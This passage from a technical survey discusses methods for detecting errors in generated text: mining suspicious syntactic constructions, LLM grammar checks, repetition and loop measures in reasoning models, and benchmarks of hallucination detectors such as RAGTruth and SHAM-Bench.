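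In one of Narayan and Gardent's examples, information gain, a standard measure from machine learning, selected a subtree linked to 76 failures, while the suspicion score selected one linked to 1,422. They then split the data by the most suspicious subtree and repeated the search within each part, which grouped related causes. Several rounds of mining and repair reduced the failure rate on four-word noun phrases from 25.3% to 2.1%, but the generator still failed on 61.2% of full sentences.

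The systems in the later competitions almost always wrote something, so Shimorina and colleagues needed another definition of failure. They proceeded as follows:

1. Calculate BLEU for every sentence in a run.
2. Count the lowest-scoring quarter as failures and the rest as successes.
3. Calculate the suspicion score of each subtree in the inputs.
4. Repeat this for every run, and count the share of runs in which each subtree is suspicious.

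Suppose a run has 1,000 sentences, so 250 count as failures. An adverbial clause with its own subject occurs in 100 sentences, of which 60 fail. Of the 900 sentences without it, 710 succeed. The score is ½ × (0.60 × ln 100 + 0.79 × ln 900), or about 4.1. A subtree that also occurs in 100 sentences but is unrelated to failure would score about 3.1, since 25 of its sentences would fail and 675 of the other 900 would succeed. The score is therefore useful for ranking subtrees but means little by itself.

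Coordination appears in 13 of the 20 subtrees that were suspicious in the most runs, and the top ones were suspicious in 70% to 73% of runs. Another five contain adverbial clauses, such as the clause with its own subject, which was suspicious in 62% of runs. When the team mined word classes instead of grammatical relations, many of the suspicious pairs combined two words of the same class, such as two adjectives or two verbs. The order of two adjectives is hard to predict because it often depends on the particular words.

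The new definition of failure creates problems that the original technique did not have. By definition, a quarter of the sentences in every run fail, even if the system is excellent, and a sentence may get a low BLEU score because its word order is good but differs from the reference. Coordination and adverbial clauses also make sentences longer, and longer sentences had lower BLEU in languages such as Czech. The mining does not compare sentences of equal length, so some of the suspicion attached to these constructions may be due to length.

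In 2012, developers could confirm a diagnosis by fixing the suspected cause and seeing failures fall. Shimorina and colleagues propose similar tests for neural systems. A developer could add training sentences containing the suspicious constructions, or tell the system which adjectives in a Romance language precede the noun. They did not run these experiments, so their list of suspicious constructions is a well-informed guess about where systems fail.

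### Grammar checks on current language models

Language models today usually generate text without a tree or a reference, so this kind of analysis cannot be applied to most of their output. Whether the analysis needs a replacement depends partly on how often these models still put words in the wrong order.

Experiments with invented languages suggest that word order itself is not a great obstacle for models. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports that models translated almost equally well whether the target language had the same basic word order as the source or a different one. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) had six models rewrite sentences according to made-up grammars. Three made no errors in two languages that put the verb first, as Welsh does. Errors were more common with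 orders that are rare among the world's languages, but the correlation was weak (0.29). Such tests are easy to score because the invented grammar determines the right answer.

In real languages, the remaining problem is often unnatural sentences, which are harder to count than misplaced words. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) used dependency trees to compare the syntax of model output and human writing. Llama-3.1's Chinese sentences were closer in structure to human English than to native Chinese. This comparison does not need a reference for each sentence, but it applies to a whole collection of texts and does not show which sentences are unnatural.

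In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), native Norwegian speakers compared the fluency of several models. A model trained without any translated text won 79.7% of its comparisons, while one trained on machine-translated examples won 60.0%.

A detector for such texts has to judge each sentence on its own. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well 53 language models do this in 30 languages. For each language, professional linguists wrote sentences involving difficult points of grammar, and the test used 50 with an error and 50 without. The models had to answer yes or no to whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues. One Finnish sentence has "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan", and three of the five models used to select the sentences misjudged it.

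The test covers grammar in general, including case endings and verb forms, so it has no separate result for word order. Burkert and colleagues scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached only 0.36, and 29 of the 53 models were at or below chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78% of the errors but also flagged 42% of the correct sentences. On average, models caught 44% of the errors and missed incorrect sentences more often than they flagged correct ones.

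These figures are a poor guide to everyday proofreading, because a sentence qualified only if at least two of the five selection models misjudged it, and the final test used the hardest ones. On a sample not selected for difficulty, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro again scored highest. A current model can therefore find most ordinary grammatical errors without a reference, which the methods of 2021 could not do. But a yes-or-no answer does not show that the model found the right error, because it may have flagged something harmless in a sentence that happened to contain a real mistake.

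Letting a model reason before answering usually helped. GPT-5.5's correlation rose from −0.07 to 0.18 on the hard sentences, but Grok 4.20's fell from 0.20 to almost zero.

Automatic judges are less dependable in languages with little training data, where models also write less well. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, on model-generated text. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar and 0.16 for the correctness of the Bashkir itself, which is too low to distinguish from chance. On correctness, the judges ranked the old GPT-2 above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, the reverse of the native speakers' ranking.

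*Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) likewise found that an LLM judge tended to give higher fluency scores than human annotators did, and that its errors were larger in several of the lower-resource languages. A developer working in one of these languages still needs native speakers to check the text, even when an LLM judge gives it a good score.

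## Repetition in freely generated text: what string measures show

Exact repetition is easier to detect than a word-order error because both copies are in the output, and a program can find them without a tree, a source or a reference. Stevens-Guille and colleagues used labels to find the Methodius outputs that got stuck in repetition, but a program can count repeated wording in ordinary text just as easily. It is harder to decide whether the repetition is a mistake.

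### Counting repeated wording

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. The repeated n-gram rate of a text is

rate = 1 − (unique n-grams / all n-grams)

For example, "it was created in X and it was created in X" has eleven words and eight 4-grams. Two of these, "it was created in" and "was created in X", occur twice, so six are distinct. The rate is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25.

Repeated n-grams are poor evidence of an error when they are very short, because good writers often reuse words. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) found that 49% of the words in human-written Wikipedia text had already occurred within the previous 128 words. Longer sequences work better. On BREAD, a benchmark for detecting redundant text introduced in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff with BREAD* (2023), a score based on the share of unique character sequences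 had an F1 of 0.82 with single characters and 0.91 with sequences of nine.

Distinct-n is the number of unique n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. For a single text, this is one minus the repeated n-gram rate. Researchers often pool many outputs before calculating it, so the score also reflects repetition between outputs. If a hundred museum descriptions all begin "Welcome to this charming museum", the shared opening lowers the pooled score even if no description repeats itself.

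The compression ratio is the size of a compressed file divided by its original size. A program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text has a low ratio. The measure does not require choosing an *n*-gram length in advance. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) also applies compression to sequences of word classes, which shows whether texts reuse sentence patterns with different words.

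| Measure | Usual object | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-gram rate | One text | Copied phrases, wherever they occur |
| Distinct-n | Many outputs pooled | The same phrases across outputs |
| Compression ratio | One text or many | Repeated strings of any length |
| Loop rule | The most recent part of a text | A phrase that recurs without a break |

Sameness across outputs is a property of the collection, not an error in one text, since each of the hundred descriptions could be faultless.

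All these scores also depend on text length. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cites evidence that the longest repeated stretch grows faster with length in natural language than in a sequence of independent random symbols. A long human text will therefore contain some long repeats. *SPA* (2026), a study of machine-rewritten articles, cut every text to 100 words to make its comparisons fair.

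Counts of exact repeats can miss repetition when the text changes slightly each time. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations. The smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "48. Volans", "49. Volans" and so on up to 88. If a program treats each number as a word, the repeated 4-gram rate of those last 41 entries is zero, because the numbers make every 4-gram different. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore strip the numbers before comparing lines.

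*GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text* (2020) detects another kind of near-copy by measuring the overlap between sentences in four ways. Two sentences might share "The monkey took a" and "bunch of bananas on the" but differ in between. Only two of the four measures detect this repetition, because the overlap is not continuous.

### Repetition rates in 2019

Two papers from 2019 showed that machine text could be far more repetitive than human text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

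Holtzman and colleagues found that 73.66% of texts generated with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Each repetition of a phrase made the model more likely to repeat it again. To reduce repetition, they proposed nucleus sampling, which draws the next token at random from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.95, only 0.36% of the texts looped.

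Welleck and colleagues measured the repeated 4-gram rate in 100-word continuations of Wikipedia text. The rate was 0.442 for greedy decoding and 0.006 for human writing. A continuation of this length has 97 4-grams, so about 43 were repeats in the average machine text and fewer than one in the average human text. The repeated 4-gram rate and the share of texts that end in a loop are different measures, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

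The team then used what they call unlikelihood training, which teaches the model to give lower probability to words that would repeat earlier text. The rate for greedy decoding fell to 0.058. They also asked crowd workers which of two continuations was more natural, this time with text generated by beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once.

| Model | Repeated 4-gram rate | Wins against the original model |
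|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.523 | |
| Penalty on single words | 0.336 | 57% |
| Penalty on repeated phrases | 0.019 | 71% |
| Both penalties | 0.013 | 82% |

People preferred the less repetitive models, though the 57% could be due to chance. But the workers were judging naturalness, and the last two models' win rates differ by 11 points although their repetition rates are almost the same. Part of the preference must therefore be due to chance or to something other than repetition.

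### Looping in current models

Looping became less common in chat models as training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times.

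At low temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one from the same family looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30%, while the larger model that generated its training data looped in 4%. Hard problems also caused more loops than easy ones. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than the large one.

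*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. One open model looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models of 2025, looped on about 5% when allowed to reason first, and neither looped on AIME problems or general exam questions. Most of these two models' loops were repeated digits. Because a correct calculation can also produce many repeated digits, the team asked for at most 500 decimal places so that an endless loop would stand out.

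Ordinary chat models still sometimes loop. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, ten for each of 3,630 prompts. On the main test prompts, which included mathematics and instruction following, between 3.2% and 8.6% of answers looped until they reached the length limit. On programming and medical prompts, about 1% or less did.

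Compressing a model can make it repeat itself far more often. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model compressed to two bits per parameter. On 500 mathematics questions, the full-precision model made no errors that involved looping. Versions compressed with three existing training methods made such errors on 11.4% to 54.0% of the questions.

These studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions of a loop, so there is no typical rate of looping. Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, but Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size across the models they tested.

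### Detecting a loop while the model is writing

A loop wastes computation until the model reaches its length limit, so developers want to detect it early. *LoopGuard* (2026) checks the last 256 tokens. Its thresholds are a share of unique tokens below 0.2 (at most 51 different tokens) and a compression ratio of 0.12. When it finds a loop, it alters the model's stored record of earlier text. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) looks for repeated n-grams at regular intervals and inserts a sentence telling the model to revise its answer if there is any repetition.

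De Negri and colleagues tested such detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged at most 5% of the loop-free answers in a validation set. They then ran the detectors on new answers for which reviewers had checked where each loop began. The table compares the repeated n-gram rate over recent tokens with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations.

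| Model | Detector | Looping answers flagged | False-alarm rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | N-gram rate | 93% | 5.2% | 148 tokens after the loop began |
| Apertus | Probe | 100% | 5.6% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 | N-gram rate | 99% | 5.4% | 231 tokens after |
| Llama 3.1 | Probe | 100% | 5.4% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | N-gram rate | 100% | 5.6% | 192 tokens after |
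| Mistral | Probe | 99% | 5.2% | 108 tokens after |

The n-gram rate detects nearly every loop, but usually too late to prevent it. Any detector that relies on copied text has this delay, because the first pass through a loop is not yet a repetition. The probes usually gave a warning on two of the three models.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most of the n-gram rate's alarms on Apertus answers would be false. Among 1,000 answers, about 32 would loop. The n-gram rate would flag 30 of them and about 50 of the others. The actual share of false alarms is probably a little lower, since the study counted an answer as free of loops if it repeated itself for a while and then stopped on its own.

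A much cruder rule, which flagged every finished answer that had reached the length limit, caught all the loops with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% or less. It worked because almost all answers that long were looping. It would probably fail on a task that calls for long answers, and it cannot save any computation because it flags a loop only after the answer has reached the limit.

Lazaridis and colleagues compared their loop detector with human readers. The detector flags an output that ends with a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, or that contains four identical lines in a row after list numbers are removed. On 81 outputs, it caught 36 of the 44 that readers judged repetitive and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 37, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.82. All eight misses involved long repeated blocks, which either exceeded 40 tokens or changed slightly each time.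 Four of the five false alarms came from lines that had no content left after cleaning.

The first two human judgments of whether an output was repetitive differed on 12 of the 81 outputs. The team also chose the sample partly by the detector's classifications, so the figures do not measure how it would perform on everyday output.

### Purposeful repetition and repeated meaning

Consider two short texts:

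> The tenant shall pay the rent. The tenant shall pay the deposit.

> Entry is free, and visitors pay nothing to get in.

The first is ordinary legal wording, which repeats the same terms so that nobody can read a difference into them. Two of its nine 4-grams are repeats, so its rate is 0.22. The second text makes the same point twice, but its rate is zero because no word occurs twice. Any threshold on the n-gram rate that flagged the second text would also flag the contract. Song refrains and the closing summaries of lectures cause the same difficulty, because they repeat earlier content and audiences expect them to.

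Methods that suppress all repetition can damage good text. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of every token that has already occurred. Lazaridis and colleagues tried a strong penalty on one of the Gemma models while it was writing a program in Rust. Code has to reuse the same commands, but the model began replacing the command `writeln!` with `writable!`, which does not exist. In 22 of 30 attempts, the output ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. A milder penalty did no visible harm in this test.

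De Negri and colleagues used an LLM judge to separate useful repetition from loops. They gave it both the prompt and the answer, and asked whether deleting every occurrence but the first would remove information needed for the task. A search that tries 41, then 42, then 43 counts as useful as long as each line checks a new number. Reviewers confirmed between 97% and 99% of the loops that the judge reported, and most of the 17 verdicts they overturned concerned lists or searches that were still producing useful content. These results are good evidence for loops that run to the length limit, but they do not show how well the judge would handle one redundant sentence in an otherwise sound answer.

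Researchers also disagree about whether a paraphrase counts as repetition. Zheng and colleagues' labelling rules exclude an argument that the model repeats in different words, "however unproductive". *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), which evaluates long research reports written by AI systems, instructs its judge to count the same content as repetition even when the wording is new. The sentence about free entry is repetition only under the second rule. Both choices are reasonable, since Zheng and colleagues wanted to find models that were stuck, whereas report readers don't want to read the same point twice.

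A measure of repeated meaning should at least ignore changes in spelling. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with ten Japanese novels, each in the normal mixed script and in a purely syllabic one. The repeated 2-gram rate was 0.60 in the mixed script and 0.78 in the syllabic one. The paper's own measure, which uses a language model to estimate the complexity of a text, barely changed. It also gave very low scores to explicitly repetitive texts, but the 2-gram rate detected those too, at 0.99. The experiment shows that the new measure is less sensitive to script, but it doesn't show that the measure can find paraphrases.

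Duan and colleagues came closer to detecting repeated meaning. They grouped a model's sentences by their internal representations and found that, before an exact loop began, the model was already returning to the same groups in different words. A detector that used these representations caught between 64% and 76% of loops before any text repeated, on average more than 1,300 tokens ahead. It also flagged between 24% and 34% of the answers that never looped. Some of those alarms may have been justified, because the test counted only exact loops as errors and would have treated an alarm as false even if the answer repeated a point in different words.

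## Hallucination detectors on shared benchmarks

A hallucination, unlike a repetition loop, can look like normal text, so most detectors estimate whether the source supports the output. A smaller group works without a source and looks for signs that the model was uncertain.

### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner tested an entailment model as a replacement for the pattern script. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They ran it in both directions to look for omissions as well as hallucinations.

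Both of the model's inputs must be text, so a template first turns each fact in the record into a short sentence. In one example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The system wrote "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Looking for | Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The output | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | Omitted |
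| Omission | The output | Blue Spice is in the riverside area | 0.97 | Conveyed |
| Hallucination | Both facts | The output | 0.11 | Unsupported content |

A check succeeds if entailment is the most probable of the three relations. The omission check tests each fact separately, so it identifies which one is missing. The hallucination check tests the whole output at once, so it can detect that something is unsupported but can't identify the remark about children as the cause. Dušek and Kasner advise checking only for hallucinations when the system may choose which facts to include, unless a list of the chosen facts is available.

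With eight handwritten templates, the entailment model and the pattern script agreed on whether a text was faulty for 93.3% of the E2E Challenge systems' outputs. Agreement fell to 87.4% with one universal template ("The *attribute* of *restaurant* is *value*").

Like the script, the model had trouble with varied wording. On the expert-annotated TGen outputs, it caught 36 of the 38 faulty texts and wrongly flagged 7 of the 362 correct ones. On the human-written descriptions, it caught only 50 of 80 and wrongly flagged 30 of 120. Many of the misses came from one noisy value, "restaurant" as the type of establishment. Ignoring it raised recall to 97.6%, but accuracy only rose from 70% to 76.5%, so false alarms remained common. One reason is that entailment is strict. The model rejected "cheap" as a description of "less than £20" because the record doesn't establish that £20 is cheap.

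Dušek and Kasner examined 100 of the model's apparent mistakes, where it disagreed with the script, and judged the model right in 45 cases and the script right in 34. Huidrom had four people, including the original two, repeat this analysis. In three of the four sets of judgments, the model was judged right more often than the script. On WebNLG, a dataset of short texts about people, places and other topics, the model was compared with crowd workers' ratings. The original analysis slightly favoured the ratings, and the repeated ones were split.

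A simpler approach is to measure how similar the source and the output are. Huidrom tested 25 similarity measures on two sets of 100 WebNLG-style texts, comparing the source facts with the output and correlating the results with human ratings of whether the text preserved the meaning. The best measures, which compare numerical representations of whole sentences, had an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.16 for BLEU. Even a much better similarity measure would be of limited use for error analysis, because leaving out the museum's closing day and inventing a café would both lower the score.

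### Splitting a text into claims

Claim checking addresses the main weakness of the entailment method, which is that it gives a single verdict on the whole output. A language model splits the output into short factual claims. The detector then searches the source or the web for evidence for each claim and labels the claim as supported or unsupported. FActScore, a well-known detector of this kind, reports the share of supported claims.

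That share depends on how the program splits the text into claims. Suppose a text says that the Quayside Museum stands by the harbour and has a rooftop café, but only the location is supported. One program might extract two claims, the location and the rooftop café, and score the text 1/2. Another might split the second claim into "the museum has a café" and "the café is on the roof" and score the text 1/3. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of detectors and benchmarks, therefore treat splitting as part of the detector and warn against comparing scores from different splitters.

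Splitting can also introduce errors. In "It opened in 1987", the program has to replace "it" with the name of the museum, or the next step may find evidence about another building. A low score can therefore result from errors in the splitting, the checking or the text itself.

### The 2021 test on basketball reports

Both methods work best when each claim matches a statement in the source. Reports on basketball games are harder, because a claim such as "the Grizzlies had a strong first half" depends on many numbers. In 2021, Thomson and Reiter ran a shared task, an open competition, on finding errors in such reports. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes the results.

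Neural systems had written the reports, each about 300 words long, from game statistics. Participants received 60 reports in which people had marked the errors, and the organisers tested their detectors on another 30, which contained 622 mistakes, or about 21 per report. The annotators checked each statement against what happened in the game, even if the system's data did not cover it. Omissions did not count as errors, since 300 words cannot convey thousands of data points.

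The best automatic detector, by Kasner, Mille and Dušek, used rules to generate correct sentences from the game data. It then selected those most similar to the sentence being checked and gave them, along with that sentence, to a language model trained to label wrong words. The table shows its results for each type of error, with examples from one report.

| Error type | Example | Recall | Precision |
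|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Monday" for a game played on Wednesday | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| Number | 59 points in the first half, when the team scored 46 | 0.777 | 0.750 |
| Word | "leading" for a player who was not the top scorer | 0.514 | 0.483 |
| Context | a player "added" 15 points, as if he were on the other team | 0 | none flagged |
| Not checkable | a season average that is too laborious to verify | 0 | none flagged |
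| Other | nonsensical phrases | 0 | none flagged |
| All | | 0.691 | 0.756 |

The last three error types had little effect on the overall figures because they were rare. In a related sample of 90 machine-written reports, which averaged 20 errors each, they made up about 1.5 of those errors. A detector could therefore do well overall and still miss every statement that was literally true but misleading.

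There were 84 mistakes that none of the automatic detectors found. Only 27 of these were simple errors, such as a wrong name or number of points. Another 26 involved comparisons between the two teams, and 14 involved the phrase "only other", as in a claim that one player was the only other member of his team to score at least ten points. To check such a claim, a detector needs the whole team's scores and the names of the players the report has already mentioned.

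Garneau and Lamontagne submitted a system that suggested errors for a person to confirm or correct. The suggestions alone had a recall of 0.503 and a precision of 0.334. After the person reviewed them, recall rose to 0.841 and precision to 0.879, the best result in the competition. Full annotation by three people cost about $30 per report, so even poor suggestions were useful if they reduced the human work.

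### Trained and prompted detectors

Many later detectors learn from labelled examples to compare the output with its source. MiniCheck takes a source and one sentence of the output, and predicts whether the source supports the sentence. Some of its unsupported training examples were made by deleting sentences from a document until the document no longer supported a claim. AlignScore is similar but splits the source into chunks, scores each output sentence against every chunk and combines the scores.

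Other detectors mark words or phrases. LettuceDetect reads the question, the source and the answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated. The RAGTruth model, a version of Llama-2-13B, reads the source and the answer and writes out the unsupported phrases.

These two detectors were trained on the same collection of texts, which Niu, Wu and colleagues built for *RAGTruth* (2024) to study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a program gives a language model relevant documents or data along with the user's request. The collection has 17,790 responses by six models, including answers to questions, descriptions of businesses and news summaries, in which people marked 14,289 hallucinated spans. In one example, the source says that the best 3D ultrasound pictures are taken between weeks 24 and 30 of pregnancy, but the answer gives weeks 20 to 32.

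Like most summarisation researchers, Niu and colleagues counted any unsupported addition as a hallucination, even if it might be true. They also counted a description as a hallucination if it said a restaurant had no outdoor seating when the record left that field empty. A detector can learn these conventions by training on the labels; otherwise, they have to be specified for it.

Prompted detectors need no special training. The developer gives a general language model the question, the source and the answer, and asks it to copy out every unsupported phrase. A program then finds those phrases in the answer and marks them.

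### Seven detectors on SHAM-Bench

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compares seven detectors on 6,461 examples from six existing datasets with human-marked spans. The six tasks are answering questions with a given source, answering questions without one, writing from data, writing biographies, summarising and translating. Where the original task had no source, GPT-5 retrieved evidence for the detectors to use.

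The main score is F1 over words. Because MiniCheck and AlignScore only evaluate whole sentences, Huang and Lane also calculated a sentence-level score, in which a sentence counts as hallucinated if it contains any marked words. The overall scores are averages over the six tasks.

| Detector | Training data | Span F1 | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | No special training | 0.498 | 0.691 |
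| LettuceDetect | RAGTruth | 0.482 | 0.638 |
| FAVA | Wikipedia passages with inserted errors | 0.381 | 0.540 |
| PsiloQA | Model answers labelled by GPT-4o | 0.239 | 0.484 |
| MiniCheck | Synthetic claims and evidence | | 0.632 |
| AlignScore | 15 datasets and synthetic examples | | 0.595 |

The RAGTruth model's narrow lead in span F1 depends on familiar data from RAGTruth, which supplies about 41% of the benchmark, including all the examples for two of the six tasks. The benchmark has nine parts, one for each combination of task and dataset. On the six parts that do not come from RAGTruth, the RAGTruth model averages 0.37 and GPT-5-mini averages 0.46. GPT-5-mini's results also vary least between tasks, from 0.40 to 0.60, while the RAGTruth model's range from 0.35 to 0.87.

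Huang and Lane conclude that trained detectors often do well on text like their training data and poorly on other text. Summarisation provides the clearest comparison because the benchmark has summaries from three datasets.

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Zhou summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
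| FAVA | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

Much of the drop from 0.835 to 0.323 probably comes from the scoring rather than a failure to generalise, because FAVA's score falls almost as far and its developers did not train it on RAGTruth. Huang and Lane calculate F1 for each text, including those without hallucinations, and then average the scores. Their results suggest that a text without hallucinations scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. About 70% of the summaries in the full RAGTruth collection have no hallucinations, so a detector that never marked a word would score around 0.70 on them, more than GPT-5-mini and slightly less than FAVA.

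Comparing detectors on the same data is therefore safer than comparing one detector's scores across datasets. The RAGTruth model scores 0.29 higher than GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth summaries but 0.06 lower on FaithBench. This reversal is good evidence that the training data matters, though weaker than the fall in the RAGTruth model's own score suggests.

Huang and Lane also found that trained detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. The RAGTruth model was trained mostly on summaries with few hallucinated words, and it marked few words in the other datasets too. PsiloQA marked too many words, because 96% of its training examples contained hallucinations. It scored 0.547 on the Zhou summaries, where older systems had hallucinated nearly half the words, but only 0.072 on RAGTruth's question answering.

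Reasoning before answering raised the overall span F1 of all three prompted models, from 0.425 to 0.498 for GPT-5-mini, from 0.298 to 0.442 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.383 to 0.425 for Olmo-3-7B. The Olmo comparison involves two separately trained versions of the model, so the difference may not be due to reasoning alone. However, Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at checking biographies and translations, and Olmo got worse at checking answers based on a given source.

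The largest improvement was a drop in false alarms. On texts with no hallucinations, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.67 with reasoning. Optimising the prompt automatically had mixed results, perhaps because the optimiser had only five examples per dataset and task to learn from.

### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

In the RAGTruth question-answering and data-to-text examples, about 4% of words are hallucinated. In 1,000 words of this text, a detector that catches 75% of the hallucinated words and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 30 hallucinated words and 48 that are not hallucinated.

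| | Hallucinated words | Supported words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The precision is 30/78, or 38%, so an editor who checked every flagged word would find that most were fine. In the Zhou summaries, about 466 of every 1,000 words are hallucinated, so the same detector would have a precision of 93%.

To reach 75% precision on the first text with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only 10 of the 960 supported words, a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A higher false-alarm rate lowers precision. On RAGTruth's data-to-text examples, for instance, PsiloQA's average recall was 0.58, but its average precision was 0.05.

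An editor who reads phrases rather than words may have less to check, since 48 false flags could belong to a handful of phrases. But the detector still has to be selective, because each of those phrases takes time to check.

### Span boundaries and missed hallucinations

Word-level F1 also penalises detectors for choosing different boundaries from the annotator. If an annotator marks all seven words of "Visitors can eat in the rooftop café" and the detector marks only "rooftop café", its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/7, so its F1 is 0.44 even though it has found the problem.

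Belikova and Rykov measured this effect on answers that several people had annotated, treating one person's spans as a detector's output. When these spans lay inside the larger areas marked by the other annotators, the average F1 was 0.605 if they counted shared characters and 0.032 if they required identical boundaries.

They propose a measure that accepts any predicted span lying entirely within a marked one. This gives full credit for "rooftop café", but a detector that predicted only a single character in every hallucinated span would also get a perfect score. They therefore recommend reporting it with a measure of overlap.

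Huang and Lane found that GPT-5-mini, with reasoning, marked at least one word in 7,542 of 10,066 human-marked spans (74.9%). Its boundaries were often far from the annotators'. Spans that were too long exceeded the annotators' by 23 words on average, and those that were too short fell short by 31.

Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed completely. It classed 64% as human labelling errors, such as marking an acceptable paraphrase or a stray fragment. Another 14% overstated what the source said, 11% added unsupported details, 7% attributed information to the wrong person or passage, and 3% used subjective language such as "cosy".

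If GPT-5.4's classifications were correct, about 1,615 of the missed spans would not be hallucinations, and GPT-5-mini would have touched 89% of the remaining spans. That figure is probably too high. Nobody checked the classifications by hand, and GPT-5.4 may miss some of the same hallucinations as GPT-5-mini because OpenAI developed both. GPT-5.4 also classified only the missed spans. Some of the 7,542 spans that GPT-5-mini touched may be labelling errors too, and removing them would lower the estimate. The analysis is a good reason to recheck the human labels, but it does not establish the detector's true recall.

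### Stronger models and whole-text ratings

SHAM-Bench does not show how well the strongest current models can locate hallucinations, because the prompted models were GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and two smaller open models. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the easier task of deciding whether each of 900 short answers contained a hallucination, without saying where.

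None of the automatic methods agreed with the human annotator as closely as a second person did. The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When the prompt defined a hallucination as anything missing from a short reference answer, the judges flagged many true additions. Asking them to look for contradictions and false claims usually reduced these false alarms. The size of the problem differed between model families and did not depend on capability alone, so a developer cannot rely on a stronger model to make up for an unclear definition.

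Some judges appear almost perfect when tested on scoring whole systems. Huidrom gave three open language models the instructions that human raters had received for WebNLG texts. The models scored each text from 0 to 100 on several criteria, including whether it covered all the data and whether it described the facts correctly. Their average correctness scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the human scores.

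This correlation is between the average scores of 17 sets of texts, 16 written by systems and one by people. Four of the systems were much worse than the rest, and their low scores account for much of the agreement. Without those four, the correlation calculated from Huidrom's published averages is only about 0.59. The judges reliably identified the bad systems but were much less reliable at ranking the good ones. They did not mark individual errors.

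The instructions affected the results here too. With a shorter prompt that did not define the criteria, the correlation on correctness for one of the models, Llama 3, fell from 0.94 to 0.25.

Huidrom also used language models to check a disputed human evaluation. Two groups of people had redone an earlier comparison of basketball reports and reached conflicting results. When scoring repetition, one group rated template-based reports the best of the five types, and the other rated them the worst. The language models' scores correlated at 0.90 or higher with the second group's and negatively with the first group's.

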